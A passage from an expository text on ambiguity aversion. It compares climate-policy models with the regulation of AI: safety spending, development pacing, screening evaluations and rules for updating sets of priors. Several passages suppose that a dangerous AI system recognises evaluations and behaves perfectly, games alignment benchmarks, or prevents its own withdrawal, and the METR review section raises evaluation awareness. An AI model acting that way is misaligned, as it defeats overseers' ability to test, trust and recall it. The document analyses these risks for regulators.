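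4. Check whether the unknowns are linked. A precaution that works best when the danger is greatest is a hedge, while one that is most likely to fail then makes the spread worse.
5. Decide whether utility measures how the world goes or the difference that the decision maker makes, and use the same measure for every option.
6. Do the full calculation if the comparison in step 3 has no consistent pattern, for example because the precaution helps most under the middling priors. The full calculation is also necessary when the options are very different from one another, as release and prohibition are, because the effect of a small change may not show which is better.

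## Comparing with climate models that include ambiguity

Since about 2010, economists have done full calculations of this kind for climate policy. Some found that ambiguity aversion has almost no effect, and others found a large one. The reasons their results differ help show how much a regulator of AI can learn from the climate case.

### The case for ambiguity in climate policy

An integrated assessment model combines a simple model of the climate with a model of the world economy. Economists use these models to estimate how much to spend on abatement, meaning cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Most use expected utility with a single prior.

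Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, argue that nobody has a good way of choosing a prior over climate models. They contrast the models with election polls. An analyst can combine polls into one forecast because the polls are roughly independent and past elections show which pollsters do well. But climate models share data and assumptions, and the world has warmed too little so far to show which model is right about the long run.

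The economic half of an integrated assessment model has weaker support than the climate half. The physical principles behind climate models have succeeded in many other applications, but assumptions about long-run growth and technical progress have a mixed record of prediction. Modellers often enter future productivity, population or abatement costs by hand, so the model has no relationship to test for these quantities. Even a model that reproduced the last century's growth might fail in a much warmer world.

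Heal and Millner accept that someone could still insist on a single prior as a requirement of consistency. They think expected utility works well for private decisions and for policies with small effects. But when many untested models disagree and humanity's future is at stake, they consider it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" to act as though the probabilities were known.

### Fixed policies and steep damages

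Millner and colleagues took 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity as their priors and gave each the same second-order weight. They then ran DICE, an integrated assessment model by the economist William Nordhaus, under three emissions policies. One was business as usual, and the other two aimed to limit carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level) or 420 (one and a half times). Each policy was fixed in advance, so emissions stayed on the same path however sensitive the climate turned out to be.

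The smooth ambiguity model needs an assumption about when people will learn which prior is right. Millner and colleagues tried two extremes, one in which all the ambiguity disappears after a single 30-year period and one in which nobody learns anything. They reasoned that any realistic amount of learning would give a result between the two.

They measured the benefit of each policy as an equivalent permanent rise in consumption. An ambiguity aversion coefficient of 0 means neutrality. They considered values of 5 to 10 roughly plausible, based on an ambiguity premium of 10% for a simple lottery. The figures below assume that the ambiguity never resolves.

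| Target | Benefit if neutral | Benefit at an aversion coefficient of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 parts per million | 0.63% | 0.76% |
| 420 parts per million | 0.09% | 0.25% |

Even this extreme aversion adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The two assumptions about the timing of learning give almost the same results.

These figures use the standard DICE damage function, under which 5°C of warming costs only 6.5% of world output. The economist Martin Weitzman thought this estimate remarkably low, since five degrees is more than the temperature difference between today and the peak of the last ice age. Millner and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with Weitzman's function. Both functions give damages of 1.7% of output at 2.5°C, but Weitzman's gives 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. With his function, the benefit of the 560 target grew from at most a few per cent of consumption to at least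 20%, and ambiguity aversion increased it substantially.

To explain the difference, they use a formula for the social discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future consumption:

ρ = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²) − ½ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, η is risk aversion, μ is average growth and ξ is ambiguity aversion. The variance of growth within each model is σ², and σ₀² is the variance of average growth between models. Ambiguity aversion appears only in the last term, where it multiplies σ₀², so it has little effect unless the models' projections of future wealth differ.

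With η = 2 and ξ = 10, the last term is 15σ₀². If the models' growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, ambiguity aversion lowers the discount rate by 0.0015 percentage points, which adds 0.3% to the present value of a benefit 200 years away. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the discount rate falls by 0.15 percentage points and the present value rises by about 35%. Growth rates are nearly the same across models under the standard damage function, because even a very sensitive climate barely slows growth, but they differ more when damages are steep.

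### Tipping points

A tipping point is an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate system, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost. Lemoine and Traeger added one to DICE and let the planner choose the best policy each year. The planner knows what the tipping point would do but not the threshold temperature that triggers it. Every temperature between the highest yet reached and 4.27°C is equally likely to be the threshold. If warming is 0.73°C and rises by 0.02°C in a year, the chance of crossing the threshold that year is 0.02/3.54, or about 0.6%. The planner learns from each safe year, because any temperature already reached cannot be the threshold.

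Without a tipping point, the best carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If tipping would raise climate sensitivity from 3°C to 6°C, the tax rises to $13.50 and peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C. The tax rises to $14 if tipping would instead cut the natural removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere by three quarters.

Ambiguity aversion adds much less. For tipping points of medium strength, even extreme aversion raises the 2015 tax by only 6% and the 2050 tax by 7% to 12%. Lemoine and Traeger likewise found in their later paper, *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

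Ambiguity aversion has two effects that partly offset each other. It usually makes the planner more eager to lower the chance of tipping this year, but it can also make the planner less concerned about how today's emissions would affect welfare before and after tipping. The first effect is stronger in this model because the yearly chance of tipping is small. If that chance were large enough, an ambiguity-averse planner might prefer to save resources for the world after the tipping point.

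### Learning and adaptive policy

In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger return to ambiguity about climate sensitivity but drop the fixed policies. Their planner starts with a best guess of 3°C and considerable doubt about it. Every year the planner observes the temperature, updates the guess and adjusts emissions, knowing from the start that it will do so.

Jensen and Traeger model a planner who learns and adapts. With standard damages, raising the planner's coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 to the 2015 social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne. The best policy is almost the same as for a planner who combines all the uncertainty into one distribution. Millner and colleagues had suggested that expected utility could be defended by showing that a more general theory gives nearly the same answer, and Jensen and Traeger have largely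 shown this for the kind of planner they model.

Ambiguity matters little here because the planner can limit the damage. If the climate proves very sensitive, the planner cuts emissions quickly, so outcomes under the bad priors are less severe than they would be with a fixed policy. The effect is much larger far from the best path. When the air already holds a great deal of carbon and climate sensitivity is still very uncertain, ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of carbon by almost 150%.

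Jensen and Traeger think this explains the large effects in studies with fixed policies. They find it questionable to tax carbon more heavily today on the assumption that better-informed governments will fail to respond later. Millner and colleagues had defended fixed policies on the grounds that politics may prevent governments from choosing the best policy. If governments respond slowly, the effect of ambiguity aversion should lie between the two results. Jensen and Traeger also assume a normal distribution for climate sensitivity, which gives very high values little probability, and they acknowledge that fatter tails might increase the effect.

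### Catastrophe, research and abatement costs

Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni studied a more abrupt danger. In their version of DICE, as Jensen and Traeger describe it, a catastrophe of fixed size either happens on a known date or never does. They found that ambiguity aversion could in principle raise or lower abatement, even in a model with only two periods.

In 2020, Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen used a version of the multiplier rule with ambiguity about both climate sensitivity and damages, and found an economically significant rise in the social cost of carbon. Their planner does not learn, which may be one reason the effect is larger than in Jensen and Traeger's model. According to Jensen and Traeger, another is that this kind of rule is close to assuming unlimited ambiguity aversion.

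In a follow-up, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) add two events that arrive at unknown times. One reveals how much damage high temperatures would do, and becomes more likely as the world warms. The other is the discovery of a technology that ends the need for carbon emissions, and this discovery becomes more likely as the planner spends more on research. The best policy includes substantial action from the start, and in some ways stronger action once the damage is known.

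Spending on research first rises with ambiguity aversion and then falls. An ambiguity-averse planner dislikes paying for research that may fail, but also places more value on a discovery that would remove a major source of uncertainty. The value of a discovery has the stronger effect at moderate levels of aversion, but the risk of failure outweighs it at extreme levels. Spending on AI safety research could follow the same pattern, since that research might also fail and would remove a large uncertainty if it succeeded.

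Barnett and colleagues calculate the single distribution that would lead an ordinary expected utility maximiser to the same policy as an ambiguity-averse one. They don't recommend a degree of ambiguity aversion, but they report this distribution so that readers can judge whether it looks plausible. A regulator who uses the multiplier rule could likewise publish the probability it implies, such as the 0.59% in the licensing example.

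Most of these models treat the benefits of abatement as ambiguous and its costs as known. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang allow for ambiguity about both. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary from the paper's publisher, gives the best cut in emissions relative to business as usual:

| What the planner is averse to ambiguity about | Best cut in emissions |
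|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.11% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% |

The last result fits the condition that determines the direction of the effect. If abatement proves expensive, people are worse off and each further cut in emissions benefits them less, so an ambiguity-averse planner cuts emissions less. The effects of ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about costs can therefore offset each other.

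Ambiguity aversion can also deter the investors who would have to pay for cleaner technology. Flammer, Giroux and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, show that people will always reject some investments under ambiguity that they would accept under an equivalent risk, but never the reverse. Ambiguity aversion could therefore strengthen a government's reason to want green investment while making private investors less willing to provide it.

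### Why the estimates differ

| Model | What is ambiguous | Policy | Effect of ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and colleagues, standard damages | Climate sensitivity | Fixed | Small |
| Millner and colleagues, steep damages | Climate sensitivity | Fixed | Large |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Tipping threshold | Adapts | 6% on the 2015 carbon tax |
| Jensen and Traeger | Climate sensitivity | Adapts | Under $4 on the social cost of carbon |

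The damage function matters most in the first pair of results, where it is the only thing that changes. It determines how far apart the priors are in expected utility. A wide range of climate sensitivities has little effect if people would be almost equally well off under all of them.

The choice of prior can matter more than the attitude to ambiguity. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered the highest threshold they assumed possible from 4.27°C to 3°C, the 2015 tax for the strongest tipping points rose by roughly 20%, to as much as $16.50. That is over three times the proportional effect of extreme ambiguity aversion for medium-strength tipping points.

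The degree of ambiguity aversion is hard to compare across these models because each coefficient, like θ in the licensing example, depends on the scale of utility. Jensen and Traeger did not go as far as the maxmin rule because their model allows worlds so bad that the rule would be useless. To use it, they would first have had to decide which worlds to leave out. A regulator faces the same problem when an expert puts the danger at 50%.

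### How far the precedent applies to AI

Climate researchers can derive a distribution for climate sensitivity from physical models and records of past temperatures. These distributions still depend on judgement, but evidence can narrow them. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate. In its sixth, it narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C and gave a best estimate of 3°C.

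Estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable basis. They are more like estimates of the tipping threshold, for which Lemoine and Traeger assumed a distribution because they could not get one from climate science. An analyst who copies the climate models should therefore spend more effort on testing different sets of priors than on refining the coefficient of ambiguity aversion.

The small effects in the models with adaptive policies also depend on the planner's being able to recover. Even after a tipping point, the planner can cut emissions faster, but nobody can adjust policy after human extinction. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, ambiguity aversion multiplies the value of lowering this year's chance of tipping by approximately

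1 + ½ × A × L

where A measures ambiguity aversion and L is the loss of welfare from tipping. If aversion adds 10% for a moderate loss, it adds 100% for a loss ten times as large. The approximation holds only for a small yearly chance of tipping and becomes unreliable when losses are very large, but it does suggest that the 6% figure should not be carried over to extinction.

Some AI failures may be reversible. Suppose the regulator in the licensing example could detect a dangerous system soon after release and withdraw it. If this reduced the loss from 1000 to below 176, even a maxmin regulator who considers probabilities up to 5% would release the system instead of testing it first. Jensen and Traeger's result is therefore a useful precedent for systems that a regulator can monitor and recall, but of little use for a system that could prevent its own withdrawal.

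Waiting also has different consequences for climate and AI policy. A government that delays abatement while it learns about the climate lets carbon build up. *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate* finds that uncertainty about the climate brings investment in abatement forward, and more so the longer learning is delayed. A regulator that delays the release of an AI system loses its benefits for a time but avoids its dangers, unless a rival releases something worse. Climate models that favour early action therefore don't imply that a regulator should hurry to release or prohibit anything. The closest counterpart to early abatement in AI policy is early spending on safety, which may need years to produce results.

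### Spending to reduce AI risk

How much a society should spend on safety is the question in Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*. In this model, people give up a share x of GDP each year until a single moment of danger, and the chance of extinction at that moment is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ(1 − e^(−αx))]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger comes after ten years and half of the risk is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies roughly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

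The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best choice is to spend 8.3%. These spending levels are high because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

Jones deals with uncertainty by simulation. The computer draws the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share of that risk from between 0% and 100%, and several other quantities from their own ranges. It finds the best level of spending for each of 10 million draws. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in 33.1% of the draws.

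This average is not the best choice for someone who is uncertain, because each draw assumes that people know the true values before they spend. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, with everything else at the baseline. The best levels of spending are then 0% and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. Someone who must choose before finding out the risk should use the average risk of 1% and spend 15.8%. The simulation shows how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions, but it does not include ambiguity aversion.

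The same model can be solved with the maxmin rule by treating ranges like these as a set of priors:

| What is unknown | Best spending under the maxmin rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP |
| Initial risk, 0% to 2% | 23.2% |
| Removable share, 25% to 75% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk, 0% to 2%, and removable share, 25% to 75% | 15.8% |
| Initial risk, 0% to 2%, and removable share, 0% to 100% | 0% |

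Ambiguity about the danger raises spending, while ambiguity about whether spending works lowers it, as with abatement costs in the climate model of Liu, Wang and Zhang. With these ranges, the two effects cancel exactly in the fourth row. In the last row, the worst prior combines a 2% risk with safety measures that achieve nothing, so spending would only make people poorer. Using ambiguity aversion to justify a large safety budget therefore first requires evidence that the money does at least some good.

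### Pacing AI development

The effectiveness of safety work is also the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). A regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe from a leading AI laboratory will never exceed a ceiling. To prevent a rival from catching up, the regulator also promises that the laboratory's development will never fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

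The numerical example relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Without any safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the group's judgements, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all of the laboratory's computing power. The research would therefore take at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 (18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay). If productivity were below 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the fitted value, no policy could meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

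That calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI itself, so the actual requirement may be higher. Gan shows that one feasible policy works at 69% of the fitted productivity. Under this policy, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. Because computing power has grown fourfold by then, the laboratory needs a much smaller share for development and can put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

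Neither Jones nor Gan applies maxmin expected utility to a set of priors. Gan comes closer, because the promises must hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out, and each productivity implies a different chance of catastrophe. But Gan's regulator must respect two fixed limits rather than rank policies by their lowest expected utility. Gan reports risk and lost services separately and leaves open how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who look for the speed limit with the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

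A worst-case guarantee like Gan's still requires a lower limit on how productive safety research might be. If the research might be almost useless, the regulator cannot guarantee that the danger will stay below that of an unprotected final model. Nobody has measured this productivity in these terms, so the regulator would have to defend a minimum of 57% or 69% largely by judgement, just as the licensing regulator has to defend a maximum of 5%.

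## Revising the set when evidence arrives

A regulator who must defend an upper bound largely by judgement would rather rely on evidence. Someone with a single prior can update it using Bayes' rule. There are several possible rules for updating a set of priors, and under the most natural one, new evidence can widen the set instead of narrowing it.

### Updating rules

Suppose the regulator in the licensing example can order a quick screening before choosing between release, testing first and prohibition. A safe system passes the screening 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 40% of the time. If p is the prior probability of danger, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

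After a pass: 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.95(1 − p))

After a failure: 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p))

Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observed result the highest probability. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991) defines this rule for sets of priors. A compromise between the two discards priors that fit the result much worse than the best-fitting prior. In the table, the starting range is 0.1% to 5%, and the compromise keeps priors that made the result at least 80% as likely as the best-fitting prior did.

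| Rule | After a pass | Maxmin choice | After a failure | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 0.04% to 2.2% | Test first | 1.2% to 39% | Prohibit |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.04% | Release | 39% | Prohibit |
| 80% cut-off | 0.04% to 2.2% | Test first | 21% to 39% | Prohibit |

Maximum-likelihood updating gives too much weight to the pass. A pass had a probability of 94.9% under the most optimistic prior and 92.3% under the most pessimistic one, so it barely distinguishes them, yet the regulator drops every prior except the most optimistic. A cut-off avoids this, but the user has to choose it. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the regulator would release the system after a pass only if the cut-off were above about 99.5%.

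### Repeated sampling

*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes models by Massimo Marinacci (2002) and by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2007) in which a person who keeps sampling from the same urn eventually learns the truth about it, so the ambiguity disappears.

Suppose you draw balls from an urn and put each one back. Each of your priors has the same weight as two imaginary earlier draws, and the set of priors allows any mix of colours for those two. After n real draws, k of them red, your probability of red on the next draw ranges from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). This range is 20 percentage points wide after 8 draws and 2 points wide after 98.

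Prior-by-prior updating does not always narrow the range, because a prior that gives one mix a probability of 1 never changes. If your set consists of one such prior for every share of red from 30% to 70%, your range is still 30% to 70% after a million draws. Discarding priors that fit the draws poorly solves this problem. If half the draws are red and you keep only the mixes that make the draws at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting mix does, your range narrows to about 40% to 60% after 100 draws and 49% to 51% after 10,000.

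*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* proposes a model in which some ambiguity may remain even though people discard the priors that fail a plausibility test and update only the rest. The model is meant to fit an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues in which violations of the sure-thing principle persisted.

A regulator rarely has close to 100 draws. With the same 15% cut-off, it would take 38 safe releases of comparable systems to remove a 5% probability of danger from the set, and about 550 to lower the set's upper end to 0.44%, the level at which the regulator would release without testing. Developers also change their systems between releases, so past safe releases may be like draws from a different urn. In climate models, by contrast, planners get a new temperature reading from the same planet every year.

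### Dilation

Some evidence widens a set of probabilities whatever the result. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. In the strict sense, dilation means that the new range of probabilities contains the old one and is wider after every possible result.

A fair coin is enough to produce it. A friend tosses the coin and hides it. She also knows whether it rained yesterday in a city you know nothing about, and your probabilities of rain run from 10% to 90%. The coin has nothing to do with the weather, so your probability of heads is exactly 50%. Your friend now tells you either "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain, or "mismatch", meaning one of the other two combinations. If r is the probability of rain, then

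P(heads | match) = ½r / (½r + ½(1 − r)) = r

P(heads | mismatch) = ½(1 − r) / (½(1 − r) + ½r) = 1 − r

Either message replaces your 50% probability of heads with a range from 10% to 90%. Under the maxmin rule, the value of a $100 bet on heads then falls from $50 to $10, and so does the value of a $100 bet on tails.

This happens because the message connects the coin to the weather. The worst prior for heads is one that makes rain unlikely after "match" and likely after "mismatch". No single prior makes heads unlikely in both cases, so they cancel out for someone who values the bet before hearing the message. The message can still be useful, because if you later learn that it rained, you can infer from "match" that the coin landed heads.

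### A screening of unknown quality

Dilation can also affect a safety evaluation. In this invented case, the probability that a system is dangerous is exactly 2%. A safe system passes the screening 95% of the time, as before, but a dangerous one passes with an unknown probability x, anywhere from 10% to 100%. The probability of danger is then

After a pass: 0.02x / (0.02x + 0.931)

After a failure: 0.02(1 − x) / (0.02(1 − x) + 0.049)

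A pass gives a range of about 0.2% to 2.1%, and a failure gives one of 0% to about 27%. Both ranges contain the original 2%, so the regulator is less certain after either result.

This happens because x could be above or below 95%. If it is below, dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, so a failure is evidence of danger. If it is above, they fail less often, so a failure is evidence of safety. The second case could arise if a dangerous system recognised the screening and behaved perfectly, while safe systems sometimes made innocent mistakes.

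Maximum-likelihood updating does not help a cautious regulator here, because it picks the upper end of the range after either result. The value of x that best fits a pass is 100%, which gives a 2.1% probability of danger, and the value that best fits a failure is 10%, which gives 27%. Repeating the screening doesn't help much either. If the results are independent given x, the range after ten straight passes is from almost zero to 3.3%, and the upper end rises with every pass.

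To prevent dilation, the regulator has to show that x is below 95%. If x were between 10% and 50%, the probability that the system is dangerous would be 0.2% to 1.1% after a pass and 17% to 27% after a failure. The regulator would still have a range, but would know that a pass lowers the probability and a failure raises it. One way to bound x is to screen systems that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. If ten of these all failed, a standard 95% confidence bound would put x at no more than about 26%. The bound is only useful if a system that became dangerous by accident would behave like those made dangerous deliberately.

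### Doubts about real evaluations

In October 2026 the AI evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

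Jurkovic and colleagues raise a doubt about the same quantity, x, the chance that a dangerous system would look safe, although their review is not an example of dilation because they did not use sets of priors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, a good score might even be slightly bad news.

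Seeing more of the evidence does not necessarily settle what it means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

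### Reversed plans and unwanted information

Prior-by-prior updating can also lead a maxmin chooser to abandon a good plan. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows this with decision trees based on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose you choose red or black, and win $100 if the ball drawn is either yellow or the colour you chose. You can choose before or after learning whether the ball is yellow. The table gives the lowest expected winnings, treating dollars as utilities.

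| Your choice | Choosing now | Choosing after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | **$33** |
| Black | **$67** | $0 |

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You win if a yellow ball is drawn, and you can choose either red or black as a second winning color. Before the draw, black is better under maxmin, because exactly 60 balls would win, while choosing red guarantees only 30. If you then learn that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds and the probability of red anything from one third to 1, so you switch to red. Economists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency.

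Anyone who foresees the switch knows that waiting amounts to choosing red from the start, which is worth $33 now. They would therefore pay up to $33 to avoid hearing free information. Someone who doesn't foresee it can do even worse. They might turn down a free bet on red or yellow and pay $1 to wait, planning to choose black. After hearing "not yellow" they switch to red, and end up $1 worse off than if they had taken the free bet, whatever the colour of the ball.

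The screening of unknown quality puts the regulator in the same position. With the utilities from the licensing example and a 2% probability of danger, the two best plans are

Test first whatever the result: 6 − 106 × 0.02 = 3.88

Test first after a pass, prohibit after a failure: 0.931 × 6 − 0.02x × 100 = 5.586 − 2x

The second plan's expected utility is as low as 3.59 if dangerous systems always pass the screening, so a maxmin regulator plans to test the system whatever the screening result. But if the system fails, the probability of danger could be as high as 27%. Testing then has a lowest expected utility of −22.5, so the regulator prohibits the system instead. A regulator who foresaw this change of plan would give up as much as 0.29 in utility to avoid a free screening.

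### The case against ambiguity aversion over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these results count against the urn choices themselves. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. They argue that people who saw that they would pay to remain ignorant ought to be embarrassed and reconsider their original choices.

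Sticking to the original plan does not satisfy them either, because it makes people respond to sunk costs. Suppose a maxmin planner starts with no prize on yellow but can buy a $100 prize on it for $30. The planner buys it and plans to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, which is worth $37 after subtracting the $30. A second maxmin planner, offered the same prize for $40, doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red instead, which is worth $33. If both then learn that the ball is not yellow, they have the same information and the same bets to choose from. Yet the first bets on black and the second on red, only because the first has already spent $30.

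Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make the urn choices are wrongly applying the caution that makes sense with a bookmaker, who may know more than they do or be able to change the odds. This explanation is plausible for laboratory bets, but it may support caution about AI, because a system that recognises a screening, or a developer who trains a model to pass one, does influence the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is a rational response to such opponents, although they would analyse it with game theory rather than treat it as a matter of taste.

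### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider proposed requiring the set of priors to be rectangular, so that prior-by-prior updating doesn't cause reversals. A set is rectangular, for a given piece of information, if combining one prior's probabilities for the possible messages with other priors' probabilities after each message always gives a prior in the set. The worst prior for a whole plan is then still the worst after each message, so a maxmin chooser has no reason to change the plan.

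Whether a set is rectangular depends on what people will learn. The usual set for the urn is rectangular if they learn whether the ball is red, but not if they learn whether it is yellow. The prior with 60 yellow balls gives "not yellow" a one-third chance, and the prior with 60 black balls gives red a one-third chance given "not yellow". Combining these gives red a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red.

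Adding all such combinations restores consistency but removes the preference for a known 60 balls out of 90, which the theory was supposed to explain. The enlarged set even includes an urn with only red balls, so the value of the bet on black or yellow falls from $67 to zero, while the bet on red or yellow is still worth $33. In the screening example, the regulator would have to treat the known 2% as though it could be anything from 0.2% to 3.8%.

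Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not apply only to convenient kinds of information. Rectangular sets are still reasonable when the probability at each stage is unknown independently of the others.

### Planning around future choices

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) accepts that people may reverse their plans and asks what they should do about it. A sophisticated planner predicts their own later choices and picks the best plan they will actually follow. In the urn example, this planner chooses black now and declines to hear whether the ball is yellow.

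Siniscalchi denies that this shows a dislike of information. Waiting provides information but takes away the ability to commit to black, and the person gives up the information to keep that ability. If people could bind themselves to a plan, information would never make them worse off, since they could always plan to ignore it.

He changes the example to separate the two effects. Without information, you can bet either that the ball is red or yellow, or that it is black. If you ask whether the ball is yellow, you can choose a separate bet after each answer. If you could commit to a plan, you would ask, then bet on yellow after "yes" and on black after "no", which is worth $67. If you can't commit, you know that you would switch to red after "no". You would then get $33 whether or not you asked, so the information is worth nothing to you but does no harm.

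A theory can fully achieve only two of three goals: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making later choices depend only on what can still happen, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. Siniscalchi sees the embarrassment that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe as a matter of their own preference about which goal to give up.

This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but someone who adopts the approach still pays to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the planner to a smoker who flushes away cigarettes, but argue that the planner can change their model, whereas a smoker can't reason away a craving. Siniscalchi answers that a person who still has the preference after careful thought has no reason to change it. That may be enough for a private person, but a public agency would find it hard to justify refusing a free safety evaluation on these grounds.

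### Updating to fit the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep the original plan and adjust the updating instead. They apply Bayes' rule only to a subset of the priors, chosen so that the plan is still the best option afterwards. In the urn example, you could drop every mix with fewer than 15 black balls. After "not yellow", red and black would then each have a probability between one third and two thirds, so you would have no reason to abandon black.

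Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) provide algorithms for these calculations in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to the smooth ambiguity model and variational rules. People who use the approach have no need to avoid information.

The drawback is that the updated set depends on the plan and the available options as well as on the evidence. The two planners who paid different amounts for a prize on yellow would hold different beliefs about the same urn after hearing the same message. The problem looks worse in the screening example. To carry on with testing after a failure, the regulator would have to discard every prior under which a dangerous system passes less than about 85% of the time. Just after the system failed the screening, the regulator would be ruling out the possibility that the screening works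 well.

The plan is easier to defend than the adjusted beliefs. A regulator can say that it chose the policy with the best guarantee before seeing the result and is keeping to that policy. It does not have to claim that a failed screening is weak evidence of danger.

### When prior-by-prior updating is safe

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when someone should choose after each result, using the updated set, and when they should choose a whole plan in advance. Choosing after each result is the same as planning in advance with an enlarged, rectangular set. The enlarged set can include priors that the person had deliberately ruled out, and Lim argues that this can't be justified as extra caution.

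In one example, a policy has an effect of either −2 or 2 in a study population, with equal probability. The effect in the government's own population may differ by up to 1, but the government is sure that the effect there is zero on average, so approving the policy has an expected value of zero. A study then identifies the effect in the study population correctly 90% of the time. If the government updates prior by prior and averages the worst cases over the two possible results, approval has a value of −0.8, and a more accurate study would make this figure lower. This happens because the government assumes that effects in its own population are small after good news and large after bad news, a combination that its original beliefs rule out.

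The evidence sorts the possibilities into groups. Assuming that every prior gives the same probabilities for the data, Lim proves that prior-by-prior updating preserves the original set only if all the priors agree on how likely each group is, and what is unknown within one group has no connection with what is unknown within another. The coin example fails this strict condition because a high probability of rain makes heads likely after "match" and unlikely after "mismatch".

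A licensing case can satisfy Lim's condition. Suppose half of all systems are of type A, with a probability of danger between 0% and 0.2%, and half are of type B, with a probability between 1% and 6%. The probability for one type doesn't constrain the probability for the other. A regulator who doesn't know a system's type faces a range of 0.5% to 3.1% and chooses to test, which has a lowest expected utility of 2.71. A regulator who learns the type releases A, with a lowest expected utility of 7.98, and prohibits B, with a utility of 0, for an average of 3.99. Under Lim's condition, more informative evidence is never worth less than less informative evidence, so a maxmin regulator has no reason to avoid it.

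### When to wait for evidence

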